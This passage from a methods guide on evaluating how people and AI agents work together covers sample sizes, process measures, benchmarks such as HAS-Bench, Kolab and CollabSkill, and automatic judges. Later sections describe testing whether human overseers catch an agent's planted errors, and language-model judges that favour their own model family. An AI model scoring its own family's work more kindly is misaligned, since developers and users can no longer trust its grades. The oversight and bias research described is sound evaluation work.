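| Average | 67.5% | 72.5% |

The real difference between the agents is 10 points, but the averages across both sessions differ by only 5. Using only the first sessions recovers the correct figures, 60% against 70%, but discards half the data. A tester can look for carry-over by checking whether the difference between the agents changes from the first session to the second, though small studies will often fail to detect it. If people are likely to learn something from one agent that helps them with another, it is safer to use a separate group for each agent.

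Breaks and short sessions reduce fatigue, and a practice task at the start lets participants do their fastest learning before measurement begins. But learning to work with an agent can take longer than any practice task. Becker and colleagues looked for improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor and found no clear trend. A study of one-hour sessions could not have checked for improvement over that many hours.

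### Dropouts, inattention and hidden AI use

The main analysis should normally keep people in the group to which they were randomly assigned and count an abandoned task as a failure, because people may leave when an agent is frustrating. Suppose 100 people start with each of two agents. With agent A, 90 finish and 63 succeed, while with agent B, 75 finish and 54 succeed. A has the higher success rate among everyone who started (63% to 54%), even though B has a slightly higher rate among those who finished (72% to 70%). If people left for unrelated reasons, such as a broken connection, the tester can report how much the result changes under different assumptions about how they would have done.

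A short comprehension test before random assignment can remove participants who don't read instructions, and it affects every group equally. Excluding people for what they do after assignment is riskier. Someone who replies "ok" to everything may not care about the study, or may have stopped reading because the agent's messages were too long. The tester should write down the exclusion rules in advance, apply them without knowing which agent each person had, and report the results with and without the exclusions.

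Participants may also use an AI that they are not supposed to have. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. Becker and colleagues found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings. Developers also used no AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks that allowed it, so the trial measured the effect of permission to use AI, which is usually what an employer can control.

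If a share q of the comparison group secretly uses an equally good AI, the measured difference shrinks to

measured difference = (1 − q) × true difference.

If 20% of people cheat, a real gain of 10 points looks like 8, and detecting it takes about 1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many participants. When a study compares two agents, people in both groups may use the same outside AI, which makes the agents look more alike than they are.

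The interviewees suggested blocking AI websites, lending participants restricted laptops and monitoring what they use. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules and keep their payment. Removing everyone who confesses can bias the results, because the people who turned to another AI may have been the ones who were struggling. Researchers should therefore keep them in the main analysis and report a second analysis without them.

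Participants can also affect each other without breaking any rules. If colleagues are in different groups, one may teach the other a useful way to instruct the agent. Recruiting people who don't know each other, or assigning whole offices to one agent, limits this. Assigning whole offices takes many more participants, though, because people in the same office tend to get similar results.

### How many sessions are enough

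Before recruiting, the tester has to decide what difference would matter. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of sessions and B in 70%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If every session is independent, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

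where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

Smaller differences are much more expensive. Telling 65% from 70% takes about 1,370 sessions per group.

These figures assume that each session has a different participant. It is cheaper to have each person do several tasks, but a patient, well-organised participant will tend to do well in all of them, so each extra session adds less information than a session with someone new. The within-person correlation ρ measures how alike one person's sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than sessions from different people) to 1 (always the same result). With m sessions per person, the number of sessions has to grow by a factor of

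1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five sessions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Each group then needs about 353 × 1.8 ≈ 635 sessions, or 128 people after rounding up. Treating the 635 sessions as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. If the tester expects one person in ten to supply no usable data, each group needs 143 people.

However many tasks each participant does, the group still needs at least 353 × 0.2 ≈ 71 people, because a small sample cannot show how much people differ.

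A within-person design can need far fewer participants because it compares each person with themselves. Someone who gives clear instructions raises the scores of both agents, and the advantage cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If each person has m sessions with each agent, the number of people needed is roughly

people = 353 · [(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m − r],

where r is the correlation between a person's sessions with different agents. If r is also 0.2, five sessions with each agent require

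353 × (0.36 − 0.2) ≈ 57 people.

If each person works with both agents over ten sessions, the study would need 57 people and 570 sessions. If separate groups work with each agent, it would need 256 people and 1,280 sessions. If ten sessions are too many for one person, 283 people could each complete one session with each agent, for 566 sessions.

The saving depends on people who do well with one agent also doing well with the other. If some people do much better with A and others with B, r is lower. At an r of 0.1, the study needs 92 people instead of 57. The correlations are hard to know in advance, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate, so it is sensible to plan for a less favourable value. None of these formulas accounts for carry-over, which biases the estimated difference between the agents, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that bias.

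If every session uses the same five tasks, the result may be very precise for those tasks but wrong for the work that customers bring. Adding participants cannot fix this, so a tester with a limited budget will often learn more by giving the same number of people a wider range of tasks.

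## Measuring how the person and the agent worked together

A team outcome shows whether a session succeeded but reveals little about why. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) tested five language models as agents on 397 tasks, with a collaborator available to help. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of the research-proposal tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, passed 1.7% of the programming tasks. The scores are almost the same, but the sessions went wrong in different ways. Claude delivered a proposal in 86.7% of its sessions, and its collaborator took only 10.9% of the steps, so it was finishing without help it needed. Llama's collaborator took 41.4% of the steps, yet only 35.7% of the sessions produced anything to grade. Teaching Claude to ask more questions might well have helped, but Llama was already getting plenty of input and couldn't use it.

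To tell such cases apart, a tester needs both the team outcome and process measures, which are numbers computed from the session record. Participants' ratings add information that the record cannot provide, such as whether they found the agent tiring to work with.

### The outcome and the effort behind it

The simplest measure of a team's outcome is pass or fail. HAS-Bench also gives partial credit, which is the average score over a task's requirements. A flight booking with the right passenger, date and cabin but the wrong city would fail, yet earn partial credit of 0.75 if the four requirements count equally. Partial credit helps show progress on hard tasks, but it can make a useless result look nearly finished.

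HAS-Bench varies how much the collaborator takes part. The collaborator can answer questions, comment on existing work, or control an action by approving it, blocking it or taking it over.

| Level | Division of work | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The agent works alone | Tested |
| A2 | The agent asks for input only at a few key points | Not tested |
| A3 | Both sides contribute | Tested, with a collaborator who mostly responds when the agent asks |
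| A4 | The person leads and the agent assists | Tested, with a collaborator who also volunteers prepared information at a fixed point |
| A5 | The person does most of the work and calls on the agent | Not tested |

In all of these experiments a language model, usually GPT-4.1, played the collaborator. People only checked the tasks. Four reviewers rated a sample of 79 scenarios for qualities such as realism and consistency, and 91.1% passed. HAS-Bench's results are therefore evidence about agents with simulated collaborators, and they vary with the model that plays the collaborator. On a subset of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 15.0% of the time alone and 26.7% to 40.0% of the time with a collaborator.

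HAS-Bench also reports a rescue rate:

rescue rate = tasks failed alone but passed with a collaborator / tasks failed alone.

The rescue rate counts only the tasks an agent fails alone but passes with a collaborator. Reports should always give a loss rate beside it, to show how many tasks the agent passes alone but fails with a collaborator. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 passed five alone and three with a collaborator. Two of those three were among the 26 tasks it had failed alone, which gives a rescue rate of 7.7%, but it also failed four of the five tasks it had passed alone.

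A further question is how much the result improves when the person puts in more effort. Shen, Chen and colleagues call this collaborative effort scaling. If U is the quality of the result and E is the person's effort, the quantity of interest is

(U₂ − U₁) / (E₂ − E₁).

In the centaur evaluations described earlier, this is the value of one more minute of human time. Suppose a report written with agent A scores 70 after ten minutes of the person's time and 72 after thirty, while a report written with agent B scores 55 and then 85. Each extra minute adds an average of 0.1 points with A and 1.5 with B. A produces the better report if the person has ten minutes, but B does if they have thirty. A test with a single time limit would show only one of these results.

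Wu and colleagues' comparison of levels gives a rough, simulated version of such a curve. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on programming tasks rose from 39.1% at A1 to 52.2% at A3 and 63.5% at A4. On research tasks it rose from 13.3% at A1 to 66.7% at A3, but only to 70.0% at A4, although the collaborator's share of the steps doubled from 7% to 14%. The last gain was a net one task out of 30, because A4 added eight solved tasks but lost seven that had been solved at A3. Across both domains, 13 tasks were solved at A3 but not at A4. A language model's review attributed seven of these failures to help that came too early and six to redundant or distracting help. A4 changes both the timing and the amount of help, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of extra effort.

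With real participants, comparing longer sessions with shorter ones would be misleading, because difficult tasks take longer and often turn out worse. A tester can instead assign time limits at random, or save a copy of the work every five minutes and have raters grade the copies without knowing when each was saved. The second method needs fewer sessions, because each one gives a whole curve of grades over time.

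### Who leads, who acts and when

Initiative entropy, which Wu and colleagues take from Collaborative Gym, measures how evenly the two sides lead. A judge, usually a language model, labels each step as leading (such as proposing what to do next or correcting the course) or reacting (such as answering a question or carrying out an instruction). If pᵢ is participant i's share of the leading steps and n is the number of participants,

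H = −(1 / log n) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The result is 0 when one side always leads and 1 when all sides lead equally often. If the agent leads eight times and the person twice, then

H = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72.

H is also 0.72 if the person leads eight times and the agent twice, so a tester should also publish each side's share. A higher H is not always better. An agent that formats a reference list should mostly follow instructions, and a person and an agent that keep overruling each other can score 1.

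The human intervention rate is simpler:

human intervention rate = steps taken by people / all steps.

In the London trip described earlier, the person took 22 of the 53 recorded steps, a rate of 0.42. Counting only messages gives 7 of 13, or 0.54. HAS-Bench gives two different values for GPT-4.1 on programming tasks at A3, 32.2% in one place and 22% in another. Two rates are comparable only if the testers counted steps in the same way. The rate also gives every step equal weight, so typing "ok" counts as much as rewriting a page.

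The rate can also miss large differences in how people behave. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated collaborator three personalities in each domain. For research tasks, these were a sceptic who demands evidence, someone in a hurry and an authoritative expert. Success rates on these tasks differed by 33.4 percentage points between the personalities, while the human share of steps differed by only one point.

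Burstiness describes the timing of interactions. If μ is the average gap between them and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps,

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ).

Suppose a person turns to the agent six times in 20 minutes, which makes five gaps. If every gap lasts four minutes, σ is 0 and B is −1. If four gaps last one minute each and the fifth lasts 16, μ is still 4 but σ is 6, so B = (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2. In a long session, interactions at random moments give a B near 0.

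Burstiness (B) cannot reach high values in short sessions. With n gaps, σ is at most √(n − 1) times μ, so B cannot exceed 0.33 with five gaps, and sessions with very different numbers of interactions are hard to compare. Burstiness also doesn't distinguish between 16 minutes of productive work and 16 minutes of waiting for a slow agent, so the record has to show who was active during the gap.

Some process measures rate the quality of each exchange. In HAS-Bench, a GPT-4.1 judge decides whether the agent's questions were precise and necessary, whether it used the feedback, and whether its requests for permission were justified. On programming tasks at A3, a GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.99 for its questions but only 0.20 for using feedback and 0.15 for making justified requests for permission.

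These averages include only sessions in which the event occurred. An agent that asks one excellent question in 100 sessions scores 1.0, so the number of questions matters as much as their quality. For the feedback score, the judge looks at no more than the next five steps, so if the agent applies feedback later than that, the judge counts it as ignored. The judge also gives credit for following bad advice.

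### What professionals do with an agent's output

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, October 2026) recorded 50 professionals working with Claude, in most cases Sonnet 5.5, on problems from their own jobs. The participants came from 40 occupations, including architecture, law, composing and engineering, and were each paid $100 for two sessions of about an hour. Their problems required expertise and led to a concrete product. They could also use their own software and other AI tools. The 100 sessions produced 115 hours of screen recordings.

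The researchers turned each recording into a graph of what the person and the AI did, with arrows showing the order. Two annotators then linked pieces of AI output to what the person did with them, which gave 692 labelled responses.

| Response | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 456 | 65.9% | Importing a generated music track into a video project unchanged |
| Modified | 132 | 19.1% | Rebuilding a suggested floor plan, keeping the zones but fixing how people move through the lobby |
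| Rejected | 104 | 15.0% | Abandoning a generated video clip because its sound was unusable |

Each share is the number of responses of that kind divided by the total of 692 responses. The architect rebuilt the floor plan in Revit, a design program, where Claude could not see the changes. A chat log would have ended when Claude delivered the plan, before the architect made these changes. Lawyers modified 41% of the output they used or rejected, about twice the share in any other field.

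Three aspects of the method probably affect these shares. The annotation rules allow "rejected" only when the person explicitly rejects something, so the count may miss output that people silently dropped. Every response also counts equally, so someone who accepts nine spelling corrections and discards a floor plan has an adoption rate of 90%. Finally, Hayati and colleagues encouraged participants to use the agent at least five times in one session and at every step in the other, so the shares describe people who were trying to use it often.

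Adoption rate doesn't measure correctness. It is perfect when the agent makes no mistakes, but also when the person accepts everything without reading it.

The graphs also show when people worked in parallel with the AI. Hayati and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of points where a workflow split into simultaneous activities by the number of arrows in the graph. Sessions with more parallel work tended to have lower satisfaction ratings (rank correlation of −0.24). The researchers suggest that working in parallel makes coordination harder.

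The cause could also run the other way. One participant, a sound designer, waited almost 20 minutes for Claude to analyse a video and had finished most of their other work by then. Claude's slowness led to both the parallel work and the dissatisfaction. The correlation is also weak. If the 100 sessions were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 2% of the time. But each participant supplied two sessions, so the true figure is somewhere between 2% and the roughly 9% expected with 50 independent observations.

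People whose interactions came in bursts also worked alone for longer before first turning to the AI in each step (a correlation of 0.35). Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined, because a long stretch of solo work is itself a long gap between interactions. Participants who reported having a clear plan before using AI also tended to work alone for longer first (a correlation of 0.53), which supports the idea that people who worked in bursts were planning.

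### When almost everyone gives a 4 or a 5

People can be unhappy with a partner that scores well, as Hanabi players were, and τ-bench's customers often reported success in sessions that the software had marked as failures. Ratings are the most direct way to learn what people think, but they are often too high to distinguish one agent from another.

After the recording sessions, Kolab's participants rated their satisfaction with the collaboration for each step of the work. Of 435 ratings, 54.9% were 5 out of 5 and 29.7% were 4. Ratings of the output were almost identical, with 53.5% at 5 and 31.0% at 4. The ratings may be high partly because the participants had chosen their own problems and 37 of the 50 described themselves as highly familiar with generative AI.

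When most ratings are at the top of the scale, a better agent can raise them only slightly. An average can also hide serious failures. Suppose agent A gets 30 fives and 70 fours, while agent B gets 80 fives, ten twos and ten ones. Both average 4.3, but one person in five rated B 2 or lower. The share of ratings at 3 or below, which is 15.4% in Kolab, is often more informative than the mean.

Specific questions help too. One architect in Kolab gave a step 4 out of 5 overall, but only 2 for how smooth the interaction felt and 3 for being able to redirect the agent. A developer who collected just the overall rating would have missed the problem. When participants work with two agents, asking which one they prefer avoids the crowding at the top, since they cannot give both the highest mark. (Live products have the additional problem that few users leave a rating at all.)

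### Why a language model is a risky judge of collaboration

Ratings from professionals are expensive, so developers would like a language model to watch the recordings and supply the ratings instead. Hayati and colleagues tested six models on this task. Given only the video, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average error of 0.685 points, compared with 0.682 for always answering 5. It did this by giving nearly every step the top rating. Its average prediction was 4.83 for steps that people had rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5.

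GPT-6 Astra had a larger average error (0.945) than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was much better at telling good collaboration from bad. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.08 for Gemini. A developer who chose a judge by average error would have picked Gemini, which could not recognise a bad session.

The models did better when they also had the workflow graph. With the video, graph and chat log, Gemini 3.8 Flash's error fell to 0.589, with a correlation of 0.30. But people had rebuilt those graphs largely by hand, partly from recordings of participants thinking aloud, so the graphs may contain some of the participants' opinions. An automatic judge in a live product would not have graphs made this way.

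The models also had to label whether the person adopted, modified or rejected the agent's output. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the three labels. Always answering "adopted" scores 0.265. When the video included the person's response, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.71 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.68. When the video stopped before the response and the models had to forecast it, they scored 0.51 and 0.49. GPT-6 Astra labelled fewer responses than most of the other models because of the cost. Rejections were the hardest to forecast, and no model scored above 0.29 on them from video alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71% of the output that people later rejected.

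Forecasting a response is partly guesswork for anyone, and Hayati and colleagues scored the models against fixed answers without comparing them to people making the same forecasts. Recognising a response that has already happened is a fairer test of a judge, and the better models do this well enough to draft labels for a person to correct.

Before relying on an automatic judge, a developer should check how many of the sessions that people rated badly also get bad ratings from the judge. This takes a lot of data when most ratings are high. At Kolab's rate, a developer would need about 650 ratings to get 100 of 3 or below. The same check applies to the GPT-4.1 judge used for HAS-Bench's process measures. Until a judge passes, using it to choose sessions for people to review is safer than using it to replace their ratings.

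### Testing whether people catch the agent's mistakes

An adoption rate shows how often people accept an agent's work, and an oversight test shows whether they accept the right things. Simulated partners are little help in measuring what people do. When HAS-Bench's simulated collaborator could only approve or block actions, GPT-4.1 never carried out a protected action without approval, but that result, like a simulated customer's "yes" in τ-bench, isn't evidence about people.

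A tester can find out what people would do by planting errors:

1. **Collect realistic actions.** These should come from the agent's own sessions, and an expert should confirm that the correct ones really are correct.
2. **Make a wrong version of each.** An exchange request might name the wrong keyboard, for example. The set should also include mistakes the agent has really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.
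3. **Mix them at random.** Half the participants see the correct version of an action and half see the wrong one, so a difficult action doesn't distort the comparison.
4. **Let people work as they normally would.** They can approve, block or investigate, and simulated services receive whatever they approve, so no mistake has real consequences.
5. **Record three numbers.** These are the share of wrong actions that people block (detection), the share of correct actions that they block (false alarms), and the time each decision takes.

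Suppose participants review 200 actions, of which 20 are wrong. With interface A they block 14 of the wrong actions and 18 of the 180 correct ones, which gives 70% detection and 10% false alarms. With interface B they block 17 and 45, or 85% and 25%. B catches more errors, but people using it also block more of everything. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(detection) − z(false alarms),

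where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A scores 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 and B scores 1.04 + 0.67 = 1.71, so B does not make errors any easier to recognise. It may still be the better choice if a missed error is very costly.

The share of errors in the test also matters. One action in ten was wrong in this example, but suppose that in real use it is one in 100. Out of 1,000 actions, people using interface A would then block seven wrong ones and 99 correct ones. Only one block in 15 would be justified, and people might reasonably stop checking. They may also be less alert when errors are rare, so a test with one error in ten probably overestimates the share they would catch in real use. Testing at the real rate requires many participants. If each one reviews 200 actions and sees two errors, observing 100 errors takes 50 participants.

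Unnecessary requests for permission make this worse. A person who has approved 30 trivial requests in a row may not read the next one.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured part of this with real people. They built VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's work as a branching diagram instead of a long text log. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about a record of a real session. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Each participant saw five records in VibeTrace and five as ordinary logs, with the formats swapped between two versions of the questionnaire.

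| Format | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 95% | 44.0 seconds |
| Ordinary log | 76% | 99.7 seconds |

People were both faster and more accurate with the diagram. But the study gave them questions to answer, whereas a supervisor has to notice problems unprompted. It also has no false-alarm rate, because participants never had to approve or block anything. Yan and colleagues could test oversight by altering a step in some of the same records and asking participants only whether to accept the work.

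One VibeTrace case study shows why false alarms need measuring. A participant asked an agent to compare two designs and present the results as a web page, and VibeTrace marked three errors in red. One came from hitting a search service's usage limit and did no harm. The other two arose because the agent had no permission to write files, so it never produced the page. Someone who intervened at every red mark would have wasted time on the usage limit.

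Yan and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. Most checked the agent's work after it finished, while others watched the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. An oversight test for such users should therefore include finished work as well as single actions awaiting approval. It should also record how long people take to undo a mistake, because a mistake found in finished work can no longer be blocked.

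## Separating the agent's contribution from the person's

When a person and an agent produce a good report together, the person may deserve most of the credit. An agent that happens to work with more skilled people will have a higher average score even if it is no better than the others. Suppose two agents are identical, and skilled participants score 90 with either one while everyone else scores 70. If six of agent A's ten participants are skilled but only four of agent B's ten are, A averages 82 and B averages 78.

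In a big study, random assignment is unlikely to give one agent much more skilled users than another, but studies with professionals are often small. If people choose their own agent, more sessions won't remove an imbalance in skill. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by estimating the skill of every person and every agent together. Its method is adapted from rating systems for multiplayer games, which have to rate individual players from team results.

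### How a session changes the estimates

CollabSkill treats the score of a session as a sum:

y = s_A + s_H + ε

Here y is the score, s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the person's skill at working with agents, and ε is noise with an average of 0 and a variance of β². Before any sessions, each skill has a normal prior, which consists of a best guess and a variance that expresses how uncertain the guess is. After a session, the software compares the score with the sum of the two guesses. It then moves each guess by a share of the difference:

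share = own variance / (agent's variance + person's variance + β²)

Suppose every guess starts at 35 and all the variances, including β², are 100. Person H scores 85 with agent A1, 15 more than the predicted 70. H and A1 each get a third of the difference, so the guess for each rises to 40. The remaining third counts as luck. The variances for H and A1 fall to 66.7, because the score gives some information about both.

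H then scores 60 with agent A2, 15 below the predicted 40 + 35 = 75. H's share of that difference is 66.7 / 266.7 = 0.25, so H's estimate falls by 3.75. A2's share is 100 / 266.7 = 0.375, so its estimate falls by 5.6. A2's estimate falls further because less was known about A2.

The second session also contains information about A1. H now looks less skilled, so A1 probably deserves more of the credit for the 85. The software can represent this with a covariance, which records how two estimates depend on each other. After the first session, the covariance between H and A1 is −33.3, so A1's estimate changes by −33.3 / 266.7 = −0.125 of the next difference. It therefore rises by 1.9, even though A1 did not take part in the second session.

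| | Start | After H scores 85 with A1 | After H scores 60 with A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person H | 35 | 40 | 36.25 |
| Agent A1 | 35 | 40 | 41.9 (40 without covariances) |
| Agent A2 | 35 | 35 | 29.4 |

The published system keeps the covariances. It stores one joint estimate for all the people and agents and solves for every skill at once, instead of updating two skills at a time, so the order of the sessions does not affect the result.

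Testing how well each participant works alone would be a poor substitute for estimating s_H. Riedl and Weidmann estimated both abilities for the people in their question-answering data and found a correlation of only 0.34 between them, or 0.64 among participants who had answered more questions alone.

### Why agents need participants in common

Suppose one group of people uses only A1 and another group uses only A2. If A1's sessions score 10 points higher, A1 may be the better agent or its users may be more skilled. The scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because adding 10 points to A1's skill and subtracting 10 from each of its users' skill leaves every predicted score unchanged. If the same person works with both agents, their skill, s_H, cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference can show which agent is better.

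Two agents can be compared even if no participant has used both. If one person has used A1 and A2, and another has used A2 and A3, the two sessions with A2 connect A1 to A3. Longer chains give less precise comparisons because each link adds noise. If no chain exists, the software still prints a ranking, but that ranking depends on the assumption in the priors that the separate groups of participants are equally skilled. Random assignment to groups would justify that assumption on average, but letting people choose their agent would not.

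Even when everyone is connected, the data determine only the differences between agents and the differences between people. Adding 10 points to every agent and subtracting 10 from every person would fit the scores equally well. CollabSkill's priors start every skill at 0 with the same variance, which makes the agents' estimated skills add up to the same total as the people's. The study's five agents total 366 points, an average of 73 each, so its 93 people average about 4. With 93 agents and five people, the people would have received most of the credit. An agent's score of 77 therefore doesn't mean that it did 77% of the work.

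### Five agents and 93 workers

Shao and colleagues recruited 93 workers in the United States through Upwork, with an average of 9.6 years of experience in their occupations. Workers received $20 per completed task, with five tasks suggested, and the three with the highest CollabSkill scores won bonuses of $100, $50 and $50. The platform gave each person tasks that matched their occupation and randomly assigned an agent for each task. Participants installed the agent on their own computers, watched a tutorial if it was new to them, and uploaded the finished files with a record of the session.

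The 386 sessions covered 165 tasks from three public collections of professional work. One task was to make a travel plan for a wedding in Istanbul, as a spreadsheet with one tab for each of four days and working links to the hotel, tour guide and restaurants.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, wrote a 100-point marking scheme for each task. In the wedding task, for example, correct times earn 10 points and having exactly four tabs earns another 10. Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code then graded the files separately, and the session's score is the average of their two grades.

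For 27 tasks, the researchers compared these marking schemes with official ones written by people. The automatic schemes covered 82.1% of the official criteria. Across 135 pieces of work, the automatic scores correlated at 0.66 with scores from the official schemes, or 0.72 after the researchers removed three outliers. This agreement is useful, but even at 0.72, one set of scores accounts for only about half the variation in the other.

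| Agent (model) | Estimated skill | Ranked first in resampling | Score working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 77.2 | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 75.2 | 23.3% | 77.2 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2 Codex) | 71.7 | 3.6% | 78.0 |
| Manus (Manus 1.6 Lite) | 71.6 | 1.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3) | 70.0 | 0.4% | 79.4 |

The published CollabSkill score is the estimated skill minus three standard deviations, which penalises agents with little data. All five agents had about the same amount of data, so the subtraction lowers each score by roughly half a point and leaves the order unchanged.

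Three of the agents also worked alone, and their ranking there was the reverse. However, the first and last columns are on different scales because the estimated skill excludes the person's contribution. Comparing Claude Code's estimated skill of 75.2 with its solo score of 77.2 would wrongly suggest that people made it worse. The sessions with people averaged 78.6 points overall, about the same as the solo runs.

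Other benchmarks support only part of the reversal. Codex ranked below Claude Code when working with people, but it beats Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), GDPval (professional tasks) and SciCode (scientific programming). Gemini CLI, however, trails Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified and GDPval, as it did when working with people.

These results date from April 2026 and cover models from early 2026. Collaborative Gym, which hosts the project, released the recorded sessions and the rating software in August. Anyone can add sessions through its *Practice CollabSkill with AI agents* page, and the results feed a live leaderboard. A developer choosing between current agents should consult the leaderboard and check the model versions, since the names "Codex" and "Claude Code" stay the same when the underlying models change.

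### How firm the ranking is

Shao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their ranking in two ways, with very different results. Under the skill model, the probability that Claude Cowork is better than Claude Code exceeds 99.9%. But when they redrew the sessions at random, with replacement, and recomputed the ranking 10,000 times, Cowork came first only 71.3% of the time.

The resampling is more believable than the model's standard deviations, which are about 0.15 points per agent. The formula for those standard deviations uses only the priors, the assumed noise and the list of who worked with whom, not the scores. If the assumed noise is too small, the standard deviations will be too small, however erratic the scores are.

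In the published results, sessions in which people told the agent who the work was for averaged 84.7 points and the others averaged 68.1. The correlation between telling the agent this and the session's score was 0.345. These numbers imply that session scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points. Each agent had about 77 sessions, so a plain average would have a standard error of 23 / √77 ≈ 2.6 points. Accounting for differences between people should reduce that, but not to 0.15, which is roughly the standard deviation the formula gives if the noise in a session is only one point.

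By the same reasoning, the difference between two plain averages would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. Claude Code's 3.5-point lead over Codex is smaller than that, so even the most interesting reversal could be due to chance.

The researchers also removed one person or one task at a time, and the top two agents and the last-ranked agent always kept their places, so those places don't depend on one unusual participant. This test is much weaker than resampling, because removing one of 93 people leaves almost all the data.

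Claude Cowork and Claude Code use the same model, so Cowork's two-point lead is an estimate of what its interface adds. Cowork has a graphical interface for people who aren't developers, while Claude Code runs in a terminal. Cowork's users also showed more of the behaviours that tend to go with good results, such as telling the agent how to behave, and an easier interface may well encourage those behaviours. But participants who failed to install an agent could skip the task without receiving a score. If the terminal agents were harder to install, more of their scores may come from people with technical experience, and the comparison would understate Cowork's advantage for everyone else.

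Another of the study's results looks stronger than it is. Workers in the top quarter by estimated skill beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter beat it in 27%. The researchers estimated each worker's skill from the same sessions they compared with the solo runs, so part of the gap is regression to the mean, as with the τ-bench tasks that Seshadri and colleagues sorted by difficulty.

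### Hard tasks and practice

The skill model has no term for task difficulty. In the worked example, H scored 60 with A2, and both of their skill estimates fell as a result. If that task was 15 points harder than average, 60 was the score they should have gotten, and neither estimate should have changed.

Random pairing gives each agent a similar mix of tasks in the long run, so task difficulty mainly adds noise to the comparison between agents. Difficulty is a bigger problem when comparing people, because the platform assigned tasks by occupation. If legal tasks were harder than the rest, lawyers would look worse at working with agents than they are.

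The obvious repair is to subtract a difficulty d_t for each task:

y = s_A + s_H − d_t + ε

With only 2.3 sessions per task, estimates of d_t from the sessions alone would be poor. The solo runs could help, because three agents attempted all 165 tasks, and their average score on a task is a rough measure of its difficulty. This measure would miss the difficulty of tasks that are easy for an agent but hard for a person to explain.

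The model also gives each person a single fixed skill level. Someone who scores 60, 70 and 80 with three equally good agents gets the same rating as someone who scores 80, 70 and 60. Participants probably changed over the five tasks, since they reported more trust in agents afterwards. Random pairing again keeps such changes from biasing the comparison between agents on average. Adding a term for the session number would show whether people were improving or tiring.

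### Judges from the same family as the agents

Claude Code and Gemini CLI graded the work, and both were also among the agents being tested. Language models often favour output from models made by the same developer. Shao and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to reduce this bias, but neither judge came from Codex's developer, so Codex could still have been at a disadvantage.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested language models as judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. On programming tasks, where running the code shows whether it works, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models. It showed no such preference on medical conversations, where a majority vote of several judges stood in for the right answer. But across all the judges, the bias shifted scores on the medical benchmark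 by up to 10 points. On a separate instruction-following test, using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A detailed marking scheme doesn't stop judges from favoring their own answers either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did when given criteria, and 1.26 places higher without them. *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to other models in their family.

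If the Claude judge added 7 points to Claude Code's sessions, the average of the two judges would rise by 3.5, which equals Claude Code's lead over Codex. But a constant bonus would not explain why the order changed between the solo runs and the sessions with people. If the same judges graded the solo runs, Claude Code had the bonus there too, yet it finished behind the other two agents. Gemini CLI finished last with people even though Gemini wrote the marking schemes and supplied half of every score. The files also contain people's own work and edits, which may make a model family's style harder to recognise. Cowork and Claude Code were compared using the same model.

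A tester can measure a judge model's bias toward its own family by comparing how different judges rate the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge one another's answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. When they instead compared different judges on the same answers, each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others.

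CollabSkill's two judges, Claude and Gemini, allow a similar check. If Claude scores work from Codex 2 points higher than Gemini does, but scores work from Claude Code 6 points higher, the extra 4 points suggest a family preference. Having a sample regraded by people, or by a model from a family that has no agent in the test, would show more clearly which judge's scores are biased.

### When the best agent depends on the person

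CollabSkill's sum also assumes that an agent adds the same number of points for everyone. The table shows how badly a single ranking can fail when this assumption is false.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 80 | 60 |
| Experts | 70 | 90 |
| Average | 75 | 75 |

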